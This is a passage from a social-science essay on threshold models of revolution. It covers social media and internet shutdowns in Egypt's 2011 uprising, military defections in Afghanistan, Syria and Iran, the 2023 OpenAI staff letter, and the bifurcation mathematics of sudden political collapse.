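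A threshold model can account for which governments survived by assuming that they were further from their tipping points. But nobody had measured the thresholds, so the same model could have accounted for any other list of survivors. Governments as well as protesters may have learned from Tunisia. After 11 February every ruler in the region knew what a crowd in a central square could do, and could spend money, make concessions or shoot before one formed. Kuran's model leaves this out because its government does not respond to events. Arab rulers also had no common protector to lose, whereas in 1989 one decision in Moscow had weakened every communist government in Eastern Europe.

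### Facebook, Twitter and the first day

Ghonim called the uprising "Revolution 2.0". *Clicks, Cabs, and Coffee Houses* (Lim, 2012) quotes his advice that "if you want to liberate a society just give them the Internet". Later research supports the narrower claim that social media helped produce the first large protest.

The first protest matters most in a threshold model, because the people who join it can't wait for a crowd. Two surveys give some idea of who these people were in Egypt. Zeynep Tufekci and Chris Wilson surveyed 1,048 participants in the Egyptian protests less than a month after the protests ended. The Arab Barometer, a regular opinion survey, covered a representative sample of 1,219 Egyptians. Together, the surveys show that social media use was highest among people who protested on 25 January, the first day, lower among those who joined later, and lowest among those who stayed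 at home. In Tufekci and Wilson's sample, 45 percent of Facebook users had received information about coordination, such as where to meet, through Facebook, while 30 percent of mobile phone users had received it by phone.

One weakness of these comparisons is that young, educated people in cities were more likely to use Facebook and might have been more likely to protest even without it. Another is that Tufekci and Wilson found their respondents by asking protesters to refer them to other protesters, which tends to over-represent people with many contacts. The organisers' accounts are more persuasive, because people turned up at the places listed on the Facebook page. A man from the small city of Damanhour, which was not on the list, read the list and travelled to Alexandria with six friends to protest.

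Twitter had far fewer users. Only an eighth of the protesters in the survey used it during the uprising, though 23 percent of those who came on the first day did. People used it mainly to report what was happening. In a large collection of tweets about the protest, 70 of those sent from Egypt before one o'clock on 25 January, or 2 percent, mentioned Tahrir. After one o'clock the number rose to 687, or 12 percent, as people reported that marchers were heading for the square. At 1:18 a journalist wrote that a march had set out for Tahrir from the High Court, and within a minute a medical student from another city had passed the message on.

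Steinert-Threlkeld (2017), in *Spontaneous Collective Action*, studied whose messages brought people out to protest. He compiled a record of daily protests in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa over 14 months in 2010 and 2011. He combined it with messages sent from known locations over the same period and counted how many connections each sender had. Changes in the level of protest followed the activity of people on the edge of the network. Activity by the well-connected core had no such effect, and some of the evidence linked it to fewer protests. These results do not fit the idea that protest spreads like a disease, in which case the best-connected people should have had the most influence.

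Lohmann's account of Leipzig suggests one reason for this. A famous activist calls for protest whatever the mood of the country, so people learn almost nothing from another call. When a student who has never posted about politics announces that she is going to the square, that is much better evidence that ordinary people are ready to act. This is an interpretation, though, and the study measures only what people did on a service that few Arabs used. Peripheral users may also have been reacting to plans they had heard about by telephone or in a mosque, in which case their messages accompanied the protests without causing them.

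### Switching off the internet

Mubarak's government acted as though the networks were essential to the uprising. It shut down the internet at about half past midnight on 28 January, according to *The day part of the Internet died* (Robertson, 2011). It also cut mobile phone service, and the Associated Press (2011) reported that some people worried about how they would reach the emergency services.

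The protests in Egypt grew despite the government's shutdown of internet and mobile phone service on 28 January 2011. Hassanpour (2017), in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, argues that the shutdown made them worse for the government. Until then the protests in Cairo had stayed in and around Tahrir Square, where the police could concentrate their forces. That day they broke out in about eight separate places across the city, and by six in the evening the police had lost control.

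Losing contact with other people could make someone more likely to protest. Suppose Karim will join once 30 percent of the people he is watching have joined. Online he follows 100 people, of whom 20 are protesting, so he stays at home. When a shutdown cuts off his phone, he goes outside to find out what is happening and sees that four of the ten neighbours in view are marching. Now 40 percent of the people he is watching have joined, so he does too. The shutdown could have kept him at home if the people he followed online had been more active than his neighbours. Hassanpour's argument therefore requires that protest was spread unevenly, with some neighbourhoods more willing to act than the country as a whole.

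The shutdown may also have angered people who had taken no interest in politics, or made them go out to look for news. According to an account from Cairo published by Index on Censorship, organisers gave up on coordinating and told people to protest everywhere.

It is hard to say how much of the growth on 28 January the shutdown caused. Before the internet went down, activists had already announced another day of protest for that Friday, and the success of the 25th had shown that a large protest was possible. Friday prayers also brought large numbers of men together in mosques throughout the city. Because the government cut off the whole country at once, researchers have no comparable Egyptian city that stayed online. The day does show that the uprising could continue without social media once it had begun.

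Later internet shutdowns have had mixed results. Bangladesh's government cut off access in July 2024 and fell less than three weeks later, but Iran's did the same in January 2026 and survived.

### The organisations behind the crowd

Tom Slee criticises cascade theories in which strangers connect online and a revolution follows. He points out that modelling society as a network is a choice researchers make, not a finding. A network model easily represents how many contacts people have and what those contacts are doing. It has no obvious place for organisations, institutions, shared identity or the difficulty of building trust, so explanations based on it leave these out. They also leave out the symbolism of dates and places, which protesters choose with care.

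The Egyptian case supports him on most of these points. The organisers chose Police Day for its symbolism. They belonged to a coalition that included the 6 April Youth, a campaign to make Mohamed ElBaradei president, the youth wings of two parties, some young members of the Muslim Brotherhood and a leftist group. Many had known one another since the pro-democracy protests of 2005. The 6 April Youth assumed that police informers were reading its Facebook page, so it used the page to find possible members and then held weekly meetings to decide whom to trust. By 2011 it had cells around the country and a database of reliable members.

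In Tunisia, the national trade union federation, the UGTT, helped organise the protests. It had branches in every region, and its local activists gave the early protests meeting places and experienced leaders. Union branches called regional strikes in January, including one in Tunis on the day Ben Ali fled.

This history can be reconciled with Steinert-Threlkeld's results. Three young men in Suez joined the 6 April Youth's Facebook group in 2010 without ever meeting its leaders or attending a meeting, and later became its representatives in the city. They would have been on the edge of a map of online connections, but they also belonged to an organisation that had spent years preparing for a day like 25 January. Counting connections does not show whether their position in the network or their membership in the organisation mattered.

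Slee also doubts that people join large crowds because large crowds are safer. A government can ignore a small protest but not a huge one, and Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there. He suggests that people may join big protests because those protests matter more. That would be coordination, in the terms used earlier, rather than fear of standing out. The Hong Kong students who expected a bigger march to bring a more violent response shared his view of the danger.

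Slee's most radical objection is to the idea of hidden preferences itself. When Tripoli fell in August 2011, a reporter wrote that everyone there seemed to have been with Gaddafi, "at least for show", and that now everyone was against him. Slee agrees with the political theorist Xavier Marquez that it is pointless to ask what these people had really wanted. In Marquez's view, they had obeyed because of a combination of threats, rewards, beliefs and habits, and they stopped when those changed. This goes too far, because how a person would answer in a secret ballot is a definite fact even when many pressures shape the answer. Researchers can estimate it, with difficulty, while a government is still in power. But nobody had done so in Libya, and the speed of the reversal in Tripoli is not enough to establish what people had preferred before.

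Slee concedes that cascade theories are popular partly for lack of rival theories that also explain sudden change. Unions and activist groups had existed for years, so they do not explain why the uprisings were sudden, but they help explain who formed the first crowd, which threshold models usually take as given.

### Bangladesh, Nepal, Madagascar and Iran

Four recent uprisings spread about as quickly as those of 2011. The table compares them with Tunisia and Egypt.

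| Country | Protests began | Leader lost power | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | 17 December 2010 | 14 January 2011 | 28 |
| Egypt | 25 January 2011 | 11 February 2011 | 17 |
| Bangladesh | 1 July 2024 | 5 August 2024 | 35 |
| Nepal | 8 September 2025 | 9 September 2025 | 1 |
| Madagascar | 25 September 2025 | 14 October 2025 | 19 |
| Iran | 28 December 2025 | did not fall | – |

In Bangladesh, students first protested against a rule that reserved 30 percent of government jobs for the descendants of people who had fought for independence. Police and supporters of the ruling party attacked them in mid-July, and the security forces killed hundreds of people over the following weeks. The Supreme Court cut the quota sharply on 21 July, giving the students most of what they had first asked for. By then the killings had become the main grievance, and the protesters went on to demand that Prime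 Minister Sheikh Hasina resign. She fled to India as crowds marched on her residence.

As in Leipzig, larger crowds followed the violence. The killings may have turned people who had tolerated Hasina against her. If so, the uprising grew partly because private preferences changed within weeks, and not only because people revealed old discontent.

Nepal fits Kuran's theory least well. Its government had won office in competitive elections, and Nepalis could criticise it openly, so they had far less reason to hide their opinions than Tunisians did. The protests began after the government blocked 26 social media platforms, and young people were also angry about corruption. Police killed 19 people on the first day. On the second day, Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned and crowds set fire to the parliament building. A shared shock can evidently bring down a government quickly without a long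 period of preference falsification beforehand.

Madagascar's protests started over cuts to water and electricity. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his government after four days, but the protests continued, and he fled the country in October after part of the army joined the protesters. An army colonel replaced him.

Iran's protests began at a market in Tehran over a collapsing currency and rising prices. By 9 January they had reached more than 100 cities and towns, according to GZERO Media's *Rising protests test Iran’s regime* (2026). Greg Brew, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought one march in Tehran might have been the city's largest since 2009. Demonstrators chanted for the death of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The government offered each citizen about $7 a month towards the cost of living, arrested thousands of people and cut off the internet. A Norway-based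 human rights group had counted 45 deaths by 9 January, while the protests were still spreading. Brew doubted that the government would fall, because it was united and still controlled the security forces, and the protests did not bring it down.

Iran's uprising was as impressive as Egypt's first week by the measures that cascade theories emphasise. It spread fast and far, and people said in public what they would once have said only in private. But it may have revealed less than the Egyptian protests did. Iranians had already seen huge crowds in 2009 and another wave of protest in 2022, so, like Poles in 1989, they had good reason to believe that many of their neighbours opposed the government. They could not learn from a crowd whether the security forces would keep obeying orders.

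### How often mass protest succeeds

Three of those four uprisings removed a leader, and they became famous partly for that reason, as did the protests in Leipzig and Tahrir Square. Researchers also have to count the protests that failed to judge how often large protests work.

Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026), in *Only a Moment in Time*, did this for the years 1900 to 2019. They looked at every country that was not a democracy in a given year and asked whether it had become one by the next. A country counted as having mass mobilisation if at least 1,000 people took part in a campaign for greater democracy that year or in either of the previous two years. In simplified form, their model is

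log-odds of a transition in year t = θ(t) × M + other factors

M is 1 if the country had mass mobilisation and 0 if it did not. The other factors are income, population and the country's years under autocratic rule. Earlier studies had treated θ, the strength of the link between protest and democracy, as a constant. Dahl and her co-authors allowed it to change over time, which improved the model's fit much more than allowing any of the other factors to change.

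For most of the century, θ was not significantly different from zero. It rose in the early 1980s, peaked just before 2000 and then fell, losing statistical significance by about 2014. The most studied successful protests, from the Philippines in 1986 to Eastern Europe in 1989 and Serbia in 2000, all took place during this unusual period.

Mass protest can remove a ruler without producing a democracy. Through most of the twentieth century, rulers were significantly more likely to lose office when they faced mass mobilisation, but before the 1980s another autocrat usually replaced them. The link between mobilisation and losing office weakened in recent decades and disappeared around 2010, close to the time of Egypt's uprising. Egypt's protesters removed Mubarak. *The Power of the Street* (Acemoglu, Hassan and Tahoun, 2014) describes how his old party's elites, the army and the Muslim Brotherhood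 then competed for power. The army won in 2013.

A handful of cases could not have produced these results. Dahl and colleagues had to relabel more than 20 randomly chosen successes from the peak years as failures before the peak flattened noticeably. Relabelling about ten failures as successes removed much of the decline after 2010. The pattern also held when they left out any one region, including the Middle East and North Africa.

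The results do not prove that protest has stopped working. Campaigns and transitions are both rare, so a modest effect could go undetected. Protesters also choose when to act, and in the 1980s and 1990s they may have targeted governments that were already weakening. The data end in 2019, before the governments of Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar fell.

The decline is hard to explain. Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen conclude in *The Pillars of Protest* (2024) that movements do better when they are large, non-violent and socially broad. But campaigns got smaller during the most successful decades and larger again after 2010, so size can't account for the change. Police violence, at least as experts rate it, can't account for it either. On a scale from 0 to 1, repression in autocracies with mass campaigns averaged 0.63 in the 1980s and 0.45 in the 2010s. Reliance on social media might fit the recent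 decline, but it can't explain why protest so seldom led to democracy before 1980. The 2026 study suggests, without testing the idea, that between the early 1980s and the early 2010s the people around a ruler had more reason to abandon him and accept reform, partly because foreign governments had become less willing to protect him.

Chenoweth found that more than 65 percent of non-violent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but only 34 percent after 2010. Even the lower figure overstates the chance that an attempt to start a cascade will succeed, because researchers count only campaigns that have attracted a sizeable crowd. If four attempts never reached that size for every campaign that did, a 34 percent success rate among the counted campaigns would mean that a little under 7 percent of all attempts succeeded.

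One of the uncounted attempts took place in Egypt. The founders of the 6 April Youth used Facebook to call a protest for 6 April 2008 in support of striking workers, and the group took its name from that protest. The president and some of the organisers were the same as in 2011, but too few people came, and the police quickly shut the protest down.

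## When soldiers and officials change sides

A government can outlast the anger of most of its people as long as soldiers, police and officials carry out its orders. Once they stop, a small protest can bring it down, or it can collapse without one. In April 2008 Egypt's police handled a small protest without help. On 28 January 2011 they lost control of the streets, and Mubarak's future then depended on whether the army would shoot. Middle East Uncovered's *Why Public Anger Doesn't Bring Down Regimes* includes an eyewitness account of whole Iraqi units taking off their uniforms and going home within hours during the 2003 invasion. The writer thinks fear held these units together until the soldiers no longer believed that Saddam Hussein's government would survive to punish them.

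*Defection* means that a soldier, official or other insider stops obeying or openly changes sides. Defecting is more dangerous than joining a crowd because a government usually knows its soldiers' names.

### A game for twenty officers

Suppose twenty officers command the troops around a capital, and the president orders them to clear the main square by force. He will lose power if most of them refuse. Each officer has to decide without knowing what the others will do. The table gives invented values for one officer's possible outcomes.

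| | President survives | President falls |
|---|---|---|
| Officer obeys | 4 | −2 |
| Officer refuses | −12 | 6 |

All twenty would like the president to go, since the best outcome for each is to have refused and seen him fall. The −12 is the punishment for a failed mutiny. If an officer puts the chance of the president falling at p, and ignores the small chance that his own choice will decide it, then

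value of refusing = 6p − 12(1 − p) = 18p − 12

value of obeying = −2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 6p

An officer does better by refusing only if p is above two-thirds. If the officers expect one another to obey, they all obey, and the president stays in office even though all twenty would have voted against him in a secret ballot. If they expect one another to refuse, they all refuse, and he is out of office by evening.

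An officer who likes the president behaves much the same way. With the 4 and the 6 swapped, his best outcome is to obey and see the president survive, but he will still refuse once p passes 75 percent. Harsher punishment has a larger effect. If the penalty for a failed mutiny is 36 points instead of 12, even an officer who wants the president gone will refuse only once p passes 83 percent. These results assume that the punishment far outweighs an officer's politics, which is realistic for a mutiny but not for every kind of disobedience.

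Singh's plotters are playing the same kind of game when they bluff other officers by announcing that they have already won. According to a review of his book in Australian Outlook, he found that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects to one of his examples, a failed coup in Ghana in 1967. The plotters controlled the messages and created plenty of confusion, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. Some officers will obey the government regardless of what they expect other officers to do, so a bluff does not work on them.

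### Why some armies refused to shoot in 2011

In *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2012), Bellin argues that in every Arab country with mass protests, the government's survival depended on whether the army would fire on the crowds. Nearly all the armies had enough men and weapons to do it, but their willingness differed.

A general can easily order his men to shoot a few violent attackers. If he orders them to shoot thousands of peaceful people who resemble them, he may ruin the army's reputation, and the men may disobey. He weighs these risks against what he would lose if the ruler fell. Bellin distinguishes institutionalised armies, where officers rise by merit and can imagine a career under the next government, from patrimonial ones, where officers owe their posts to family, sect or political favour and may lose everything along with the ruler. In the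 officers' game, a patrimonial army changes the payoff of 6 to something like −2, so refusing is never the better choice.

| Country | Army's ties to the ruler | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | Small and professional, with no business favours from the ruler | Refused to shoot |
| Egypt | Professional and not related to Mubarak, but with large business interests under his protection | Declined to shoot |
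| Bahrain | Sunni troops, some of them foreign, serving a Sunni king against mostly Shia protesters | Shot protesters |
| Libya | Units that mirrored the country's tribes | Split, leading to civil war |
| Syria | Mostly Alawite commanders under an Alawite president, with mostly Sunni conscripts | Shot protesters, relying on Alawite units |

The crowds also watched the soldiers. On 13 January a video spread through Tunisia showing troops refusing to fire on protesters and apparently shielding them from the police. On 31 January an Egyptian military spokesman said on state television that the army would not use force against the people. Each event made protest safer, and the bigger crowds that followed made shooting even less attractive to the generals.

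Bellin's account fits Tunisia and Bahrain well. It is less useful for Egypt, where she says the army had interests both in shooting protesters and in holding fire, because it would have fitted a massacre too. She thought Assad would be in mortal danger if Syria's uprising grew too large for his Alawite units to suppress and he had to rely on Sunni conscripts. The uprising grew and many soldiers defected, but he stayed in power for another 13 years. His government largely confined Sunni conscripts to their bases, according to The New Arab, and left most of the fighting to militias linked to Iran.

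Evidence from a larger sample also counts against the idea that conscripts won't shoot people like themselves. Good Authority's *Why Iran’s conscript army didn’t side with protesters* (2026) reports a study of more than 36,000 days of protest around the world between 1997 and 2015. Conscript armies were no less likely than volunteer armies to use violence when responding to protests, and governments deployed them more often. One reason is that many governments exempt or exclude the people they trust least from conscription.

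### Afghanistan in August 2021

The United States spent nearly $90 billion over two decades on Afghanistan's army and police. Starting on 6 August 2021, the Taliban took 33 of the country's 34 provinces in ten days. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR), traces the change in soldiers' expectations to February 2020, when the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw. In 2019 American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes, so a commander under attack could hope for help if he held out. After the agreement, according to the Afghan general Sami Sadat, the average soldier switched to "survival mode" and became open to offers.

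The Taliban constantly offered government soldiers the chance to surrender. They surrounded outposts, then telephoned the commanders or sent village elders to say that no help was coming and that the soldiers could leave alive if they handed over their weapons. In May 2021, 26 outposts and bases in four provinces surrendered after private talks like these. The Taliban also falsely claimed that the Americans had secretly agreed to give them particular districts.

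A former senior official described to SIGAR how one surrender led to another. Some police had gone unpaid for months, and when the Taliban offered them 5,000 afghanis for their journey home, the police left. Nearby soldiers assumed that the police had made a deal and that they themselves would be butchered, so they ran as well. In Spin Boldak, some policemen were still fighting when the Taliban told them by loudspeaker, "Your commanders have already surrendered."

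These soldiers had an easier choice than the twenty officers, because they could save themselves without overthrowing anyone. To leave, a soldier only had to believe that the posts on either side of him would not hold, since the worst outcome was to stay after the others had left.

Afghan soldiers could behave this way without liking the Taliban. Seven northern provinces fell within five days, although the north had resisted the Taliban more fiercely than anywhere else since the 1990s. Expectations were only part of the problem, because many posts had also run out of ammunition, food or water, and President Ashraf Ghani's feuds with northern leaders had left some of the region's defenders without support. Such places might have fallen whatever their defenders expected.

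Better evidence comes from people who could still fight. A squadron commander told SIGAR that he reached Kabul on 14 August with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots, ready to defend the city. Ghani fled the next day, and everyone who could fly an aircraft left for Tajikistan or Uzbekistan. Most such accounts come from former officers and officials, who have reason to blame the president or the Americans, but we know how fast the collapse was without relying on them.

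### Syria in November and December 2024

Farhan al-Khouli, a 23-year-old conscript, was guarding an outpost near Idlib on 27 November 2024 when an officer phoned to warn him of an approaching rebel convoy and tell him to stand and fight. The post had only three of the nine soldiers it should have had. He changed into civilian clothes, dropped his rifle and started walking. "When they saw one person flee, everyone started to toss their weapons and run," he said in Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* (2024).

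Aleppo fell on 29 November. EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, dates the fall of Hama to 5 December and Homs to 7 December, and on 8 December Assad fled to Russia. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad’s Army*, 20,000 to 30,000 rebels advanced against at least 60,000 government troops. More than 6,000 soldiers had gathered at an air base east of Aleppo to form a new defensive line, but they scattered when their commander could not be found.

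Syrian soldiers had been badly paid and fed for years, so misery alone doesn't explain the timing of the army's collapse. They could also now expect less help from abroad. Officers from Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah had run much of the army's command. Many of the Iranians left in the spring of 2024 after Israeli air strikes, and most of the Hezbollah fighters left in October to fight Israel in Lebanon. In *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, Sayigh (2024) thinks the tipping point for senior commanders may have been the sense that Assad could no longer get foreign support when he needed it. He finds the same concern in the Egyptian, Libyan, Algerian and Sudanese armies before they abandoned or split from their leaders.

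The ethnic ties that had kept the army together in 2011 now worked against Assad. Alawites had lost tens of thousands of men defending him and had still become poorer. Sayigh argues that an army recruited so heavily from one community was vulnerable to that community's grievances. By the end, more than 30,000 young Alawite men were evading conscription. Surrender had also become less frightening, because the rebels generally treated prisoners well. One Alawite soldier woke on 8 December to find an armed rebel in his room and his comrades gone. The rebel drove him as far as Homs, fed him and told him to go home to his family.

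It is unclear how much the rebels' drones contributed. One senior officer told New Lines Magazine that the drones "burned us down", while a lieutenant said his men had shot them down with rifles. An officer who blames drones may also be excusing his own retreat. In Aleppo, many residents saw so little fighting that they thought commanders had sold the city.

### Why Iran's forces held in January 2026

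*Tehran regime fears defections as Iran's nationwide movement defies containment* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026), from an American think tank critical of the Iranian government, counted protests at 574 locations in 185 cities. By 13 January, an Iranian official had put the death toll at about 2,000. The government later acknowledged several thousand deaths, and some reports put the toll in the tens of thousands. Yet Nakhoul (2026), in *Why Iran's clerical regime still holds as protests rage*, found no sign of a split among security leaders.

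Iran's rulers didn't need to rely on the conventional army, which mostly guarded buildings. They also have the Revolutionary Guards, created after the 1979 revolution to protect the new system, and the Basij, a paramilitary force under the Guards. Basij members are often recruited from intelligence officials' personal networks and go through intense ideological training. The Guards own a large part of the economy, so many of their officers would lose their livelihoods as well as their posts if the government fell. According to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, the authorities also reportedly brought in up to 5,000 Shia militiamen from Iraq, who had no neighbours in the crowds.

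The government also portrayed the protesters as foreign agents and terrorists, which gave its security forces a reason to see them as enemies. Past experience probably discouraged refusal too. The security forces had obeyed in 2009 and 2022, so anyone thinking of refusing had good reason to expect his colleagues to obey again.

Still, The Jerusalem Post reported that on 9 January the Guards' intelligence organisation published a warning that personnel who deserted or disobeyed would face trial, and then removed it. The warning shows that commanders thought disobedience was possible, but not how much of it there was. RUSI's *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?* found few credible indicators of high-level defections, and Journal of Democracy reported no significant ones even during a later military attack on the country. However, the absence of visible defections is weak evidence of private loyalty,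 since Syria's front lines were also quiet until Khouli received his phone call.

### The letter at OpenAI

A similar shift can happen in an organisation where nobody risks prison. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday morning about 500 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. By evening more than 700 had signed, and later reports put the total at about 740, or 96 percent. Late on Tuesday the company announced an agreement for Altman to return.

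One signatory was Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. He later testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

For most employees, signing carried little risk. Microsoft had offered Altman a job and, according to the letter, had promised jobs to all the other employees, so they would not have been unemployed if the revolt failed. Refusing to sign could have hurt them. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed with the company. If Altman came back, he could also see who had not signed.

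That December, Business Insider reported that long-serving staff had called colleagues late on Sunday night to urge them to sign. It also quoted an employee who said nobody had actually wanted to work for Microsoft. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman, said in 2024 that some staff had been afraid to oppose him. But she was a party to the dispute, and many employees had posted messages supporting him under their own names over the weekend.

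The letter recorded public preferences. Nobody held a secret ballot, so we cannot tell how many of the 740 signatories wanted Altman back, how many wanted to save the company or their shares, and how many did not want to be the colleague who hadn't signed. One person could easily have had all of these reasons. Even the order of signing would not separate these motives, since the earliest signatories included people with a great deal of money at stake.

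### How rulers keep insiders apart

OpenAI's staff could call one another all weekend and watch the number of signatures rise. Rulers who fear their own officers try to keep those officers from coordinating this way. Their methods, known as *coup-proofing*, include promoting people for loyalty, moving commanders around, planting informers and setting up rival forces to watch one another.

Informers alone can keep a unanimous group silent. Suppose one of the twenty officers wants a majority for refusing the president's order. He has to sound out ten others, and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting him. The chance that none of them does is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so he will probably be in prison before he learns that everybody agreed with him. Makhlouf Makhlouf, a Syrian colonel who deserted before Hama fell, told Reuters that officers who complained about corruption had to answer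 to a military court, as he had done more than once.

Rival forces are another obstacle. Even if all twenty officers trust one another, they still have to guess what the presidential guard will do, and they may never meet its officers.

The number of people whose allegiance matters most can therefore be very small. Iran's Revolutionary Guards and Basij have close to a million members in a country of 90 million, and far fewer people command them. In Tunisia, the army leadership's refusal was enough. But commanders have this influence only while their subordinates obey, and in Syria conscripts were walking home while their generals were still planning new defensive lines. Rulers will remain exposed to such disobedience unless machines can replace soldiers.

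Coup-proofing also weakens an army against other enemies. The anthropologist Thomas Barfield told SIGAR that Ghani feared a military coup and sidelined the generals who stood the best chance against the Taliban. Officers who are afraid to speak to one another will also not tell the ruler the truth, so he may not know how much of his army is left. Khouli dropped his rifle on 27 November 2024. Syria's high command ordered all troops to full combat readiness the next day, and the rebels took Aleppo on 29 November.

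## Why change is slow and then abrupt, and whether it can be foreseen

Syria's army held together through more than 13 years of war and then dissolved in 11 days. A threshold model could explain this contrast without a new and much stronger cause. In such a model, steady change in underlying conditions can produce a long calm and then a sudden collapse.

In a second 2026 paper, Bianca Ishikawa and Fontanari extended his solution of Granovetter's model from a single instigator to a committed minority of any size. In their main example, the other people's thresholds cluster around 50 percent, with few at either extreme. If s is the committed share of the population and x(t) is participation in round t, then

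x(t+1) = s + (1 − s) × (3x(t)² − 2x(t)³)

The table shows where participation settles if only the committed minority takes part at first. The last column shows how quickly a small disturbance fades if people can leave as well as join.

| Committed minority (percent) | Final participation (percent) | Rounds for half of a disturbance to fade |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 11 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 17 | 2.4 |
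| 11 | 22 | 9.1 |
| 12 | 100 | – |

If the minority grew by one percentage point a year, participation would rise from 6 to 22 percent over six years. One more point of growth in the minority would then take participation to 100 percent. As the minority grows, the low equilibrium and the tipping point move towards each other. They meet at 25 percent participation, when the minority is one ninth of the population. If the minority grows any larger, neither exists. Mathematicians call this a saddle-node bifurcation.

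In Kuran's main cases, harsh penalties keep open opposition at zero until the jump, so even the slow rise from 6 to 22 percent would not occur.

### How long a doomed order can last

An order doesn't collapse as soon as its equilibrium vanishes. Participation grows in each round by F(x) − x, the height of Granovetter's curve above the diagonal, and just past the bifurcation the curve clears the diagonal by very little. Let e be the gap at its narrowest, u the distance from that point, and a the curvature, which measures how sharply the curve bends away. Then

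growth per round ≈ e + a × u²

Crossing a short stretch of length du takes du / (e + a × u²) rounds. Adding these up over the whole passage gives

T ≈ ∫ du / (e + a × u²) = π / √(a × e)

With a = 1, a gap of 0.01 gives about 31 rounds and a gap of 0.001 gives about 99. Kuehn (2008) derives this inverse-square-root law for continuous time in *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations*. *Dynamical mechanism behind ghosts unveiled in a map complexification* (2021) covers models that move in steps, as Granovetter's does.

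In Ishikawa and Fontanari's example, a is 4/3 and e is 27/32 of the amount by which the committed share exceeds one ninth. A committed minority of 12 percent therefore needs about 31 rounds to bring in everyone, and one of 11.2 percent needs about 99. Calculated round by round, participation in the 12 percent case is 26 percent after ten rounds, 36 percent after 20 and 98 percent after 30. Someone at round 20 who extended the trend of the previous ten rounds would have expected 46 percent at round 30.

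The length of a round depends on how often people can see and respond to one another. If they do so daily, 99 rounds take a little over three months. If they meet once a week, as the Leipzig crowds did, 99 rounds take nearly two years. Faster communication could therefore shorten the slow phase without changing anyone's threshold.

After an equilibrium disappears, a system can still move slowly near where it used to be, and mathematicians call this slow stretch a "ghost". *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (2026) describes systems that pass through several ghosts in a row, pausing repeatedly on the way to a new state. A politician could easily mistake such a pause for a recovery.

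The inverse-square-root law assumes a smooth curve with an ordinary bend. Kuehn shows that a flatter curve prolongs the delay. If growth per round is e + u⁴, a gap of e = 0.001 takes almost 400 rounds instead of 99. A sharp enough kink in the curve can remove the lengthening delay. Nobody knows the shape of the curve for a real country, so the formula explains why an order might linger but can't be used to predict when it will end.

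Conditions also keep changing during the passage. According to *Slow Passage through a Saddle-Node Bifurcation in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2023), they move past the tipping point before the jump by a distance proportional to the two-thirds power of their rate of change. If they change a thousand times more slowly, that distance is a hundred times smaller, but they take ten times as long to cover it.

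Chance can also start the jump early, while the low equilibrium still exists. *Timing and Shape of Stochastic Autocatalytic Burst Formation* (2019) calculates how long random shocks would take to carry a system past the tipping point. This time grows exponentially with the cube of the distance between the equilibrium and the tipping point. If the exponent is 1, doubling the distance raises it to 8 and makes the time about 1,100 times longer, so a month becomes about 90 years. A country can therefore go from practically safe to fragile as the distance shrinks, and the shock that finally starts the jump may be no bigger than dozens that failed to. The French sociologist François Chazel credits the historian Nikki Keddie with helping to launch the broader idea that drastic consequences need not have equally important causes.

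### Comparing the build-up with the final phase

The table gives one possible pair of durations for each of six cases.

| Case | Start of build-up | Build-up | Final phase | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Revolution of 1905 | 12 years | Crowds fill the capital to fall of the dynasty, 1917 | 4 days |
| Iran | Fall in oil revenues after 1975 | about 2 years | Early demonstrations, by September 1977, to the Shah's departure, January 1979 | about 16 months |
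| East Germany | Young people's loss of faith in socialism from the mid-1980s | about 4 years | 4 September to 9 November 1989 | 66 days |
| Egypt | Pro-democracy protests of 2005 | about 6 years | 25 January to 11 February 2011 | 17 days |
| Afghan forces | American withdrawal agreement, February 2020 | about 17 months | 6 to 15 August 2021 | about 10 days |
| Syrian army | Uprising of March 2011 | over 13 years | 27 November to 8 December 2024 | 11 days |

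Other start dates would be just as reasonable. Egypt's build-up could begin with the failed protest of April 2008, the killing of Khaled Said in June 2010 or Bouazizi's self-immolation that December. Depending on the choice, the build-up lasted from twice as long as the final phase to more than a hundred times as long. Historians also choose the start of a final phase afterwards. They date Egypt's from 25 January because that protest grew and the one in April 2008 did not.

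Iran's protests took more than a year to drive out the Shah, so even an unexpected revolution can have a fairly slow final phase. A table of famous collapses also leaves out changes that never became abrupt. Mexico's ruling party lost its first state governorship in 1989, its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000. American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in Gallup's 1996 poll to about 70 percent in the early 2020s. Polls and elections recorded both changes as they happened. These cases show that a large shift in allegiance can stay gradual, which the threshold model also allows.

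### How accurately would a forecaster need to measure?

Well-informed people with much to lose have misjudged how close they were to a revolution. Three days before the Russian monarchy fell, Kuran reports, the British ambassador cabled London about "some disorders" but "nothing serious". The Tsarina thought the strikers would probably stay at home if the weather were very cold. In September 1977 a CIA study described the Shah's position as very secure. In the spring of 1978 Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. That December, his lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

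In his 1995 article, Kuran argued that such surprises would recur because people would keep concealing their preferences. The sociologist Randall Collins was more hopeful about prediction. In the 1980s he had argued that the Soviet Union was overextended and would eventually break up, though he expected this to take decades. The two positions are compatible if researchers can recognise that a state is weakening long before they can say when it will fall.

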